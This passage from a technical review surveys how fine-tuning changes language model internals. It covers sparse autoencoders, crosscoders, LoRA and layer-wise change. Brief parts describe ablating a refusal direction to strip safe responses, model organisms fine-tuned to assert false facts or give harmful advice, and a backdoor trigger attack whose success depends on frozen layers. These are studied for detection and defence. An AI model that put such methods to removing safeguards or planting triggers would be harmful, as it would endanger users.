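Other studies test whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the base model still works on the tuned model. *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane et al., 2024) found that it usually does, with the first version of Gemma 2B as an exception. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) confirmed this in six models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. Switching from ordinary text to chat text raised the variance that a base model's SAE left unexplained by about 5%. Applying the SAE to the chat model's activations added another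 2% to 3%, so the change of model mattered less than the change of text.

Galichin and colleagues then selected tokens on which the two models' vectors differed clearly (cosine similarity below 0.9), about 13% to 17% of all tokens. On these tokens, the models shared only 10% to 50% of their active features. Galichin and colleagues infer that the concepts in the dictionary remain usable but become active in different contexts, which they call feature drift. If they are right, large changes in active features are compatible with the view that tuning mostly reuses what pretraining built.

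Some of these changes affect behaviour. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues picked the 64 base-SAE features that responded most specifically to harmful requests and combined them to approximate a direction known to control refusal. Removing this direction cut the share of safe responses from nearly 100% to about 10%. Features picked in the same way from the base model had a much weaker effect, and only 5 of the 64 appeared in both sets.

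*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports a similar result for fine-tuning on maths problems. Most of the change was in a few features, and setting those to zero quickly reduced accuracy. Zeroing random features did not, but that is a weak comparison because most features in a large dictionary are inactive on any given text.

The SAE's dictionary can also stop fitting the model's vectors after fine-tuning. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) examined CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After standard fine-tuning, the original SAE reconstructed the vectors worse than an all-zero guess, and about 80% of the features it had found were gone. This is stronger evidence that fine-tuning rewrites features than low similarity between active features is, though it comes from a different kind of model.

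### Crosscoders, and why some of them invent features

An SAE trained on the base model has no feature for a concept that only the tuned model represents. Lindsey and colleagues proposed the crosscoder in 2024 to find such concepts. A crosscoder is one dictionary trained on two models at once. For each input it computes a single list of feature strengths fⱼ, and uses it to rebuild both models' vectors:

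base vector ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + constant

chat vector ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat) + constant

Each feature j therefore has two directions, dⱼ(base) and dⱼ(chat). If the base model's vectors contain nothing that corresponds to the feature, training should shrink dⱼ(base) to zero. Lindsey and colleagues turned this into a score:

Δⱼ = ½ × [1 + (‖dⱼ(chat)‖ − ‖dⱼ(base)‖) / max(‖dⱼ(chat)‖, ‖dⱼ(base)‖)]

A score of 0.5 means that the feature is equally important in both models, and a score near 1 marks it as "chat-only".

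*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many features that appear chat-only in the original crosscoder design also exist in the base model. The design keeps the number of active features low with an L1 penalty, which adds fⱼ × (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖) to the training loss for each active feature. This penalty can produce false chat-only features in two ways.

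The first is "complete shrinkage". If a feature fires at strength 1 and a model's vector contains an amount a of the concept, training sets the length b of the feature's direction in that model to minimise (a − b)² + λb, where λ is the weight of the penalty. The minimum is at b = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a concept present at strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model gets lengths of 0.8 and 0. The feature's score is then exactly 1, even though the base model has the concept at a fifth of the chat model's strength.

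The second is "latent decoupling", in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a chat-only feature and one or more features that serve the base model. If f is the feature activation and each direction has length 1, the penalty is 2f for either one shared feature with two directions or two separate features with one direction each. The penalty therefore does not favor the shared feature, although it describes the concept accurately. Minder and colleagues found chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

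One study tested crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. To find features falsely marked as chat-only, it measured how well each one explained the base model's vectors when freely rescaled. The L1 crosscoder marked 3,176 features as chat-only, and most of them failed this test.

The remedy is to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of inputs. Long directions are then no longer penalized, so training has no pressure to shrink them, while two features for the same concept take up two of the limited places. Most of the chat-only features that remained passed the test, including features for harmful requests, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own feelings.

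Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features affected the output. They added the features with the highest Δ scores to the base model's vectors, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and compared the predictions with the chat model's. On the first few tokens of a response, the top half of these features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the bottom half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the score did not separate important features from unimportant ones. Over full responses, all the BatchTopK features together closed 59% of the gap, so the dictionary misses much of what chat training changed.

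A crosscoder cannot show whether training created a concept because, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge, the method does not distinguish a new feature from an old one that now activates in other contexts. This is the distinction between rewriting features and the drift that Galichin and colleagues describe.

Standard crosscoders also tend to miss small changes, because features common to both models help more with reconstruction and take most of the available places. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) address this by training the dictionary to predict the difference between the two models' vectors as well as the vectors themselves. They label 20% of the features as shared and allow only the other 80% to explain the difference. They also train on responses written by each model, which makes the differences larger.

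They tested the method on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned for one narrow purpose:

- Two learned to state false facts, for example that professional bakers recommend a 450°F oven for cakes.
- Six learned to give harmful advice on money, health or sport, which also led to bad behaviour on other topics.
- One learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it.
- One learned to express a liking for cats, although its training data consisted only of number sequences.

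Delta-Crosscoder found a feature that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten cases. An earlier design with designated shared features succeeded in six, and two BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded in four or five. When Kassem and colleagues compared a model with an identical copy of itself, all the features reserved for differences scored close to the midpoint, so the method did not produce a false difference.

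Kassem and colleagues also added the features they had found to the vectors of the models from before the narrow training. In most cases this produced the trained behaviour. With the cake feature added, for instance, the untuned model endorsed the 450°F claim that it otherwise rejected. The later layers could therefore already use these directions, which fits the view that fine-tuning activates mechanisms the model already has. The result does not show that the model already contained the false fact, since the added direction may have supplied it.

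### Traces of narrow fine-tuning on unrelated text

Narrow training also changes a model's vectors on text unrelated to the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models of the same four kinds, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and its starting model on 10,000 random texts, subtracted one set of middle-layer vectors from the other, and averaged the difference at each of the first five token positions.

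To interpret the average difference, the researchers converted it into the words most strongly associated with it. Depending on the model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were related to the fine-tuning topic. For a model trained on false baking facts, the words included "Culinary". Adding the difference to the tuned model's vectors while the model answered ordinary prompts made it produce text that resembled its fine-tuning data.

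They then gave these results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. With five test prompts to try, it identified at least the general purpose of 91% of the models. Without the difference vectors, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 test prompts. It named specific details correctly for 30% of the models with the vectors and 1% without them.

CKA and Procrustes distance would miss a shift that is the same on every text, because both discard common shifts.

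Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect overfitting. Every training example in a narrow dataset shares a topic, so a model can reduce its training error by representing that topic all the time. To test this, they replaced the tuned model's value along the difference direction with the starting model's value. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested. On ordinary text, predictions improved in the Qwen and Llama models, which is consistent with overfitting, but not in Gemma 3 1B.

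This experiment included a kind of control that Chopra's study lacked. The researchers repeated the replacement along 64 other directions, each the difference between two vectors that the starting model produced at random positions. They avoided purely random directions because those might have little effect on later layers, which would make the real direction look important by comparison. The control directions had almost no effect in the Qwen and Llama models but had more in Gemma, where the researchers think fine-tuning shifted the vectors more generally.

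Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents substantially weakened the traces, and with equal amounts of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. Mixing in ordinary documents also made the models adopt the false facts less strongly, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Broad chat training left few traces or none. The result is good evidence that narrow training shifts a model's vectors everywhere, but it does not extend to the varied training that turns a base model into an assistant.

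### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Schulman and colleagues (2025), whose work Hugging Face summarises in *LoRA Without Regret*, found that LoRA can match the task performance of full fine-tuning when developers configure it correctly. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the weight matrices of models tuned with each method and showed that the internal changes can differ even when the models score equally well.

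They used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a ranked list of directions, called singular vectors, each with a number for its strength. For every strong direction yⱼ in the tuned matrix, they looked for a counterpart among the original directions xᵢ. They call yⱼ an "intruder dimension" if

maxᵢ cos(yⱼ, xᵢ) < ε,

where ε is a cutoff that they varied. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and in LLaMA2-7B, LoRA usually produced intruders among the ten strongest directions of the weight matrices. Full fine-tuning almost never did, and mostly made small adjustments to the existing directions. LoRA with a very high rank (2,048) resembled full fine-tuning.

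Shuttleworth and colleagues linked the intruders to forgetting, which they measured as worse performance on pretraining text or unrelated tasks. In RoBERTa models trained at various learning rates, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting. To test for a causal link, they weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix. In one LLaMA2-7B model trained on maths, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse.

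LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning after training on a single task, except at high learning rates. But when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, each task added its own intruder dimensions, and the LoRA models forgot earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned models did.

*The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) offers an explanation for the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. A change to a weight matrix creates an intruder only if it is strong enough in one direction to stand out from the matrix's existing directions. LoRA concentrates its change in a few directions, while full fine-tuning spreads it over many, so that each stays below the threshold. The paper's formula predicted the threshold to within a factor of two in 82% of layers across 18 LoRA-tuned models. With update size held constant, forgetting depended on whether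 layers crossed the threshold. The number of intruders may still be a poor guide to their effect, since *VeFA* (2025) found layers where only a moderate number of intruders accounted for much of the update.

These results all concern weights, whereas comparisons of hidden vectors suggest that LoRA changes the model less than full fine-tuning does. In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026), full fine-tuning lowered the deepest layers' CKA with the original model much more than LoRA did. The overall weight change is often smaller with LoRA too, by a factor of about seven in the reinforcement-learning runs that *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes.

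Fine-tuning can add new structure to a model's representations even when it changes them little overall. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports a CKA above 0.93 between a Gemma model's vectors before and after LoRA training, in every layer tested. It also compares the original vectors with LoRA's contribution alone, for which CKA was only 0.05 to 0.08 at layer 18. LoRA's contribution at that layer grouped the inputs in a way almost unrelated to the original model's grouping, but it was too small a part of the whole vector to lower the overall score by much.

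## Whether the changes concentrate in the last layers

Studies since 2020 have mostly found that fine-tuning changes a model's vectors most in the layers near the output. Developers often rely on this pattern by freezing the lower layers during fine-tuning or placing LoRA's additions only in the upper ones. The cause is less clear. The last layers may change most because a new task requires them to compute something different, or only because training gives them larger updates.

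### The claim in text, speech and robot models

For language models, the claim goes back to work on BERT. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) fine-tuned a 12-layer BERT separately on MultiNLI, on SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a passage) and on dependency parsing (identifying grammatical links between words). The study measured the similarity between pairs of tokens within each model, using pairs drawn from 5,000 tokens, and correlated the similarities before and after training. As with CKA, a score of 1 means both models arrange the tokens in the same way.

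On Wikipedia sentences, the layers nearest the input hardly changed. How far down the changes reached depended on the task. After MultiNLI training, the second-to-last layer still had a similarity of 0.84 to the original. After SQuAD training, the model resembled the original up to layer 7 and then diverged steeply. After training on parsing, it diverged from layer 4 or 5. When the researchers froze the lower layers during training, MultiNLI accuracy didn't fall significantly until they froze the last two layers as well, while parsing performance fell with far fewer layers frozen.

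Merchant and colleagues suspected that the larger changes in the last layers were partly a by-product of training. The training signal starts at the output and can weaken as it travels back to the input, so the early layers would change less. They also found much larger changes on text from the fine-tuning task than on Wikipedia, so the change measured at each layer depends partly on the text used. Zhou and Srikumar's study of BERT also found the largest changes in the higher layers.

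Speech models show the same pattern, possibly for a different reason. *Layer-Wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model* (Pasad, Chou and Livescu, 2021) studied wav2vec 2.0, which learns from unlabelled audio by picking out the true version of a hidden segment from decoys. In the pretrained model, representations became less similar to the raw sound features in the middle layers, then more similar again in the later ones. Fine-tuning the model to transcribe speech changed the top layers most and removed this later increase in similarity.

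Pasad and colleagues inferred that the pretrained top layers were a poor starting point for transcription. To test this, they reset the top one to three layers to random values before fine-tuning. The word error rate fell from 49.0% to 44.1% with ten minutes of labelled speech, but only from 20.3% to 19.8% with one hour and from 11.3% to 10.9% with ten hours. If random values are a better starting point than the pretrained ones, the poor fit of the pretrained values could explain why those layers changed, regardless of how strong a training signal they received.

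Recent studies of language models also find the largest changes in the last layers. Li and colleagues compared four models with their fine-tuned versions and found that CKA dropped most in roughly the last 10% of the layers.

The pattern also appears in vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and control a robot. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, compared two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. OpenVLA produces movements as discrete tokens, while researchers had fine-tuned the other version, OpenVLA-OFT, to produce continuous values. Grant and colleagues showed both models the same images and took the cosine similarity between their average vectors at each layer:

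| Layers | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| 1 to 15 | above 0.999 |
| 16 to 28 | falling from 0.997 to 0.980 |
| 31 (last) | 0.917 to 0.938 |

They conclude that fine-tuning reshapes the final third of the network. If its length stayed the same, a vector at the last layer would have moved by 35% to 41% of that length, compared with less than 5% in layers 1 to 15. But averaging the vectors before comparing them can hide changes that differ from image to image. Both models had also already learned to control robots, so the comparison mostly captures the switch to a new output format. Versions of OpenVLA-OFT trained on different sets of tasks were much more alike at the last layer, with similarities of 0.973 to 0.992.

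*Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) reports that after a vision-language model was trained to copy demonstrated robot movements, the CKA between its text tokens and those of the pretrained model fell with depth, down to 0.34 at layer 24. The model also became much worse at answering questions about images. With an added training term that kept each layer close to the original model, CKA averaged 0.95 across layers. The drop in similarity near the output therefore resulted from the training method and was not required for robot control.

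### Fifteen models and 240 runs

Billa made the broadest test of the claim, with 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models of 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Of these runs, 226 used nine models of at most about 350 million parameters. These models include encoders such as BERT, where each token can draw on the whole text, and decoders such as GPT-2, where each token can draw only on earlier ones. Two of the nine, Mamba and RWKV, carry a running memory from token to token instead of using attention. The other 14 runs used larger versions of two decoders, OPT and Pythia.

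Billa trained each small model on Wikipedia sentences with four or five objectives. Some resembled pretraining objectives, such as predicting the next token or filling in hidden text. Two others, SimCSE and Barlow Twins, train a model to give two versions of a sentence similar vectors without making the vectors of all sentences similar. Billa groups these two as contrastive objectives.

Before and after each run, Billa recorded the model's vectors for 290 fixed inputs at seven depths: 10%, 25%, 40%, 60%, 75%, 90% and 100% of the way through the layers. Billa measured the change Δ at each depth d, by Procrustes distance and by 1 − CKA, and fitted a straight line:

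Δ(d) ≈ αd + β.

A positive slope α means that change tends to grow towards the output. In ordinary training, the slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs on the small models, by both measures. The exception was nearly flat, at −0.03. The slope was also positive in all 12 ordinary runs on the larger models, for which Billa used only Procrustes distance.

The fitted slope can be positive even when the middle layers change more than the last. When Billa trained Pythia-160M with SimCSE, the Procrustes distance was 0.13 at the shallowest depth, between 0.98 and 1.18 at the next five, and 0.57 at the last. The slope is strongly positive (0.42) because the first point is so low, but the middle of the network changed about twice as much as the end. Billa describes the 189 profiles as rising steadily or nearly so, but this run and several others with Pythia do not fit that description.

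How strongly change concentrates in the final layer also depends on how a decoder arranges attention and the MLP within each layer. In a **sequential block**, the MLP takes as input the vector after attention has added to it, as in the earlier formula for h′ₗ. In a **parallel block**, attention and the MLP both take the same incoming vector. GPT-2 and OPT use sequential blocks, while Pythia and CodeGen, a model for computer code, use parallel ones.

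The table gives the final layer's share of the total change across the seven depths. If the change were spread evenly, that share would be 14%. The CKA column shows Billa's averages over all objectives and ordinary training settings. The Procrustes column is calculated from the distances Billa lists for one run per model, in which training continued with the pretraining objective.

| Model | Type | Final layer's share, CKA | Final layer's share, Procrustes |
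|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | Encoder | 37% | 21% |
| BERT-base | Encoder | 41% | 27% |
| Pythia-160M | Decoder, parallel | 47% | 28% |
| CodeGen-350M | Decoder, parallel | 56% | 25% |
| BERT-large | Encoder | 57% | 37% |
| RWKV-169M | Running memory | 57% | 33% |
| Mamba-130M | Running memory | 69% | 42% |
| GPT-2 medium | Decoder, sequential | 98% | 62% |
| OPT-125M | Decoder, sequential | 100% | 56% |

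According to Billa's CKA figures, practically all the change in GPT-2 and OPT happens in the last layer. With Procrustes distance, the two models still have the highest last-layer shares, but about 40% of the measured change is at earlier depths. The results differ partly because 1 − CKA shrinks roughly with the square of a small change. If the change halves, Procrustes distance also halves, but 1 − CKA falls to about a quarter. CKA also has low sensitivity to weak directions. In the OPT run, Procrustes distance was 0.075 at 90% depth, while 1 − CKA rounded to 0.000.

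The averages hide large differences between objectives, especially in the parallel models. By CKA, the last layer of Pythia-160M accounted for 59% of the change when training continued with next-token prediction, but only 7% with SimCSE.

Billa also found that in eight of nine models, the slope tended to be steeper when the new objective was further from the old one, although each correlation is based on only four or five objectives. Billa estimated this distance before any training by comparing the two objectives' gradients at the last layer, which give the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the training error.

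BERT's slope was steepest for judging whether one sentence follows another, an objective at only a moderate distance. Its pretrained output head predicted "yes" for 88% of Billa's inputs, though only half were true pairs. Training had to correct this bias, and nearly every input pushed the last layer in the same direction. As in the speech model, the top of the network changed most where its existing behaviour was poorly suited to the new task.

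### Larger updates as a rival explanation

All of these profiles could arise simply because later layers receive larger weight updates, which would change their vectors more regardless of what they encode. Billa's standard setting encourages this by giving each layer a learning rate 5% lower than the layer above it. In a 12-layer model, the bottom layer's rate is therefore about 57% of the top layer's. The unequal rates cannot be the whole cause, since the slopes stayed positive when Billa gave every layer the same rate.

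The size of the updates at each depth also depends on the training method. *NormTune* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA and two related methods. On reasoning-heavy tasks, these three methods changed the weights less than full fine-tuning did, and the gap was largest in the early layers. On other tasks, the early layers showed no such gap.

This affects Billa's largest models, because Billa had the resources only for LoRA above 1.4 billion parameters. In Pythia-160M, where Billa used both methods with SimCSE, full fine-tuning produced the mid-network hump described above. With LoRA, the distance stayed below 0.12 up to 90% depth and then jumped to 0.48. The positive slopes in the largest Pythia models may therefore be weak evidence about full fine-tuning at that size.

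To separate the size of the updates from other causes, Billa used a control called **equal-step**. After each training step, it rescales the update so that every layer's weights change by the same proportion. If W is a layer's weights and ΔW is the update that the optimizer proposes, the new weights are

W + τ × (‖W‖ / ‖ΔW‖) × ΔW, with τ = 0.001.

The control rescales the optimizer's step in every layer to length 0.001 × ‖W‖ without changing its direction. Suppose an early layer and a late layer both have weights of length 50, and the optimizer proposes a step of length 0.01 for the early one and 0.10 for the late one. The control multiplies the early step by 5 and halves the late one, so both have length 0.05.

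If larger updates were the only cause of the slope, it should disappear under this control. A slope that remains could have more than one cause. Layers that take equal steps can still change by different total amounts, because steps in the same direction move a layer further than steps that partly cancel out. Changes can also accumulate across layers, because the vector carries earlier changes forward. If 12 layers each added an independent change of the same size, the total would be √12, or about 3.5, times the change after one layer. The measured slope would be smaller if the vectors also grew with depth.

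Billa's runs with the lower half of the layers frozen show that a change can grow or shrink as it passes through layers whose weights stay the same. In BERT-base, the distance rose from 0.058 at 10% depth to 0.090 at 40%, though the layers in between were frozen. The change presumably began in the embedding table, which was still being trained. In GPT-2, the distance fell across the frozen layers, from 0.091 to 0.016. Any remaining trend with depth may therefore partly reflect how a network passes changes along, not just where the new task required them.

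### What happened when every layer took equal steps

Billa applied the control to five of the small models. Each cell in the table gives the Procrustes slope in ordinary training, followed by the slope with equal steps.

| Model | Pretraining objective | Hidden spans | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (sequential) | 0.27 → 0.24 | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.67 | 0.64 → 0.67 |
| OPT-125M (sequential) | 0.21 → 0.30 | 0.19 → 0.39 | 0.33 → −0.23 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
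| GPT-2 medium (sequential) | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.85 → −0.01 | 0.65 → 0.38 |
| Pythia-160M (parallel) | 0.13 → 0.00 | 0.18 → 0.02 | 0.42 → −0.11 | 0.28 → −0.24 |
| CodeGen-350M (parallel) | 0.27 → 0.16 | 0.31 → 0.16 | 0.40 → −0.15 | 0.28 → −0.16 |

The slope remained in 10 of the 12 cases with sequential blocks, and in most of those it was at least as steep as before. With parallel blocks it remained in only 2 of 8 cases, both in CodeGen. This count treats Pythia's slope of 0.02 on hidden spans as a collapse, which is reasonable because the slope shrank by 90%.

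The objective mattered as well as the architecture. In the four decoders, the slope usually stayed positive when the objective resembled pretraining, but it did so in only two of the eight contrastive runs. Billa's explanation is that a decoder's early layers get almost no training signal from contrastive objectives. The control enlarges these weak updates to the same relative size as all the others, so the early layers take full-sized steps in directions that are mostly noise.

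The distances support this explanation, but they also make the collapsed runs hard to interpret. When Billa trained OPT-125M with SimCSE, the distance at 10% depth was 0.009 in ordinary training and 1.19 with equal steps. In all six contrastive runs that lost their slope, the distance was between 0.75 and 1.20 at every depth, out of a maximum of 1.41. Billa had chosen τ to keep the total change similar to that of ordinary training, but in these runs the control altered the whole network drastically. The runs confirm that the usual profile needs small updates in the early layers, but they are weaker evidence of where a model would change if it could learn the task well with equal steps.

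With its pretraining objective, the distance for Pythia rose from 0.37 at the shallowest point to 0.96 at 40% depth, then fell to 0.48 at the last layer. A straight line fitted to these distances has a slope of 0.00, even though the change was uneven across depths.

With only two parallel models, which also differ from the others in their training data, these results could not establish that block type causes the difference. Billa's runs on larger models give a further reason for doubt:

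| Model | Ordinary training | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M (sequential) | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| OPT-1.3B (sequential) | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M (parallel) | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| Pythia-1.4B (parallel) | 0.174 | 0.265 |

These runs all used next-token prediction. Among the small models, only OPT kept its slope under the equal-step control. At the larger size, both OPT and Pythia kept a slope, and Pythia's was steeper. The slopes in ordinary training hardly differed between sizes, so similar profiles can have different causes in small and large models. Each equal-step figure at the larger size comes from a single run, and two sizes per family are too few to show how the trend continues.

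Billa concludes that the rule "later layers change more" is true but incomplete, because its cause varies with architecture, objective and scale. This conclusion is fair for the kind of training studied, but all the runs used one Wikipedia corpus, and none involved instruction tuning, RLHF or images. The control runs stop at 1.4 billion parameters. They also equalize how much the weights change, but not how much each change affects the model's output, which can differ greatly between layers.

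For instruction tuning, the two explanations have therefore not been separated. Zhao and colleagues found that both the vectors and the attention weights changed most in the top layers of models with up to 32 billion parameters, but they used no control of this kind.

### Predicting the sensitive layers before fine-tuning

Other work suggests that the changes concentrate in the middle layers. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) claim they can use a model's existing vectors to predict which layers fine-tuning will affect most, without knowing the training data. They tested five chat or instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, on five datasets.

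They fine-tuned each model, then restored five neighbouring layers to their earlier weights and measured how much the error on test data rose. Repeating this along the network gave each layer a score, and they call the layers with the largest rises "critical". Each model's layer ranking was similar across datasets, with average correlations between 0.61 and 0.87. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the error rose most when they restored middle layers.

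The prediction comes from the model before this fine-tuning. For each layer ℓ, Liu and colleagues averaged the CKA between its vectors and those of the two layers on either side:

δ(ℓ) = ¼ × [CKA(ℓ, ℓ−2) + CKA(ℓ, ℓ−1) + CKA(ℓ, ℓ+1) + CKA(ℓ, ℓ+2)].

The measure δ compares layers within one model, unlike the before-and-after comparisons described so far. A low δ at a layer means that the model reorganises its representation sharply around that layer. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this happened mainly between layers 8 and 14, and little changed after layer 15.

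Layers with low δ tended to be the critical ones. The rank correlation between δ and the error after restoring a layer ranged from −0.51 to −0.97 across the five models and five datasets, and from −0.84 to −0.88 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. These figures probably make the link look more certain than it is. Neighbouring scores share four of their five restored layers, so both curves are smooth, and two smooth curves can correlate strongly by chance. When Liu and colleagues restored three layers at a time in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the correlations on the two datasets they report weakened from about −0.84 to −0.70 and −0.64.

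Their interventions are better evidence that these layers are special. They fine-tuned models on data containing a backdoor, a trigger phrase that makes the model answer harmful requests. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack succeeded on 35% of test prompts. Freezing the five highest-δ layers during training reduced this to 17.7%, and freezing the five lowest-δ layers reduced it to 9%. The order was the same in the two other models they tested. In a separate test, training only the five lowest-δ layers reduced the error on new data faster than training only the five highest-δ layers.

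This account is compatible with Billa's because the two studies measured different things. Billa measured how far the vectors at each depth moved, while Liu and colleagues measured how much the tuned model's performance depended on the new weights in each group of layers. A small change to the weights in a middle layer, such as layer 12, can be essential to a new skill, and the layers above can amplify its effect so that the last layer's vectors move furthest.

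There is a conflict only if one accepts Liu and colleagues' stronger claim that critical layers "undergo the most significant modifications". Their experiments do not show this, since they report neither how much the weights changed nor how far the vectors moved. Their method also cannot isolate the last layer, because they restored it only together with the four layers before it.

Billa tested only base models, while Liu and colleagues included only one base model, Llama-2-7B. In that model the correlation was weak or absent, between −0.31 and 0.15, so their prediction may work only for models that have already had some post-training.

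## Whether the layers that change most are the ones that matter

Fine-tuning usually changes the last layers most, but the new behaviour may still depend on small changes elsewhere. Billa's equal-step control tests why the last layers change. To test whether the behaviour depends on those layers, researchers have to remove, freeze or swap parts of a model. Even if the tuned model needs a layer for its task, training may not have changed that layer, and it may not be a good one to train.

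### Change and importance in four smaller models

Li and colleagues measured change and importance in the same models. They fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on two datasets for each of three tasks: judging whether a review is positive, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French.

To find the parts that each tuned model relied on, they used **edge attribution patching** (EAP). An edge is a connection from one component u to a later one v, for example from an attention head to an MLP. Ordinary patching would test an edge by replacing the signal it carries with the signal from a corrupted input, such as a review with its emotional words masked. The researcher would then measure the effect on L, the logit of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong one. A model has too many edges to test each one this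 way, so EAP estimates the effect from gradients:

S(u→v) = | average over inputs of ∇L · Δa |.

Δa is the change in v's input when u's signal comes from the corrupted text, and ∇L is the rate at which L changes for small changes in that input. If the input shifts by 2 units and L changes by 0.5 per unit, the score is 1. The estimate assumes that this rate stays constant, which may not hold for large shifts.

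Li and colleagues therefore checked the 400 highest-scoring edges with real patching. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges. The method finds edges that matter more than average, but the drop from patching random edges shows that edges outside the top 400 matter too.

In every model, a few layers held most of the importance. Its distribution scored between 0.40 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 (all in one layer) to 1 (evenly spread). The most important layers were often not the ones whose attention patterns had changed most. CKA had fallen most near the output. Li and colleagues call the correlation between change and importance weak but give no coefficient.

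The changes in the last layers may still matter despite this mismatch. EAP scores everything the tuned model uses, including mechanisms learned in pretraining that fine-tuning did not change. For example, an attention head that finds the relevant word in a passage can be essential to the tuned model even if it is the same as before fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on one task usually got worse at a different kind of task, and that the decline tended to be larger when the two tasks' important components overlapped more. The correlation between overlap and decline was 0.5 in GPT-2 Small and positive in the other three models.

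To test whether the shared components caused the loss, Li and colleagues froze those components while training Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B on the first task. In all nine combinations, the model did better on the second task than after ordinary fine-tuning, by 2% to 84%. But freezing any large part of a model can limit forgetting, and they report no run that froze the same number of randomly chosen components. They also do not say how well the partly frozen models learned the first task.

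### The case for the middle layers

Zhao and colleagues argue that the middle layers matter most for instruction tuning. They compared base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo2 at 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. In the 32B model, CKA between the two versions began to fall at about layer 56 of 64, from above 0.98 to about 0.94. The distance between their average vectors was below 1 in most layers but exceeded 12 in the last five.

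Zhao and colleagues then swapped blocks of layers between the base and SFT models. In OLMo2-13B, replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.001. Replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. They saw the same pattern on other tests and models.

These differences are too small to show where the gap between the two models comes from. Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 test items per dataset when they compared vectors. If the swaps used the same sample, the three differences amount to one, two and three questions. A swap can only locate the source of a gap if the two models' test scores clearly differ, and here almost any mixture of the two scored the same.

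Their second experiment produced larger effects. They divided each model into five equal groups of layers and added LoRA to some groups only, keeping the total number of trainable parameters roughly constant. They then tested the models on GSM8K, the school maths problems:

| Model | LoRA in all layers | Best middle setting | Depth of that setting | First fifth only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 28% | 37.5% | 20% to 40% | not given |
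| OLMo2-13B | 27% | 30% | 20% to 80% | 22% |
| OLMo2-32B | 29% | 32% | 20% to 60% | 25% |

Training only the last fifth of the layers also did badly, giving 13.5% in OLMo2-1B against 19% for all layers. A finer test divided OLMo2-13B into tenths and used a dataset of toxic and harmless statements. Accuracy rose from 45% for the first tenth to 48% for the fifth tenth, then fell to 38% for the last.

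The results are good evidence that training only the last layers works poorly for these models. The advantage of the best setting over training all layers is less certain, because the best setting differed from model to model, and choosing the best of several after seeing the scores exaggerates its benefit. Oddly, the best 32B model scored below the best 7B model, which suggests that something other than the choice of layers was limiting the scores.

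Zhao and colleagues go further and conclude that the top layers overwrite old knowledge while the middle layers absorb new knowledge safely. The LoRA experiment can't show this. When only the middle layers can change, the model has to learn the new skill there, but it may learn it elsewhere when every layer is trained. They also found little overwriting. On one set of prompts, OLMo2-13B's perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, was 14.53 before training. It rose to 14.54 after training the middle layers, 14.65 after training the last fifth, and 14.70 after training all layers, an increase of only about 1%.

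### Swapping layers when the two models behave differently

Swaps are more informative when post-training has clearly changed the behaviour. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked base and SFT models whether German textbook summaries were written by a human or an AI, and scored the answers with d′, which measures how well a judge separates two classes. It is 0 at chance and negative when the judge tends to label the classes the wrong way round.

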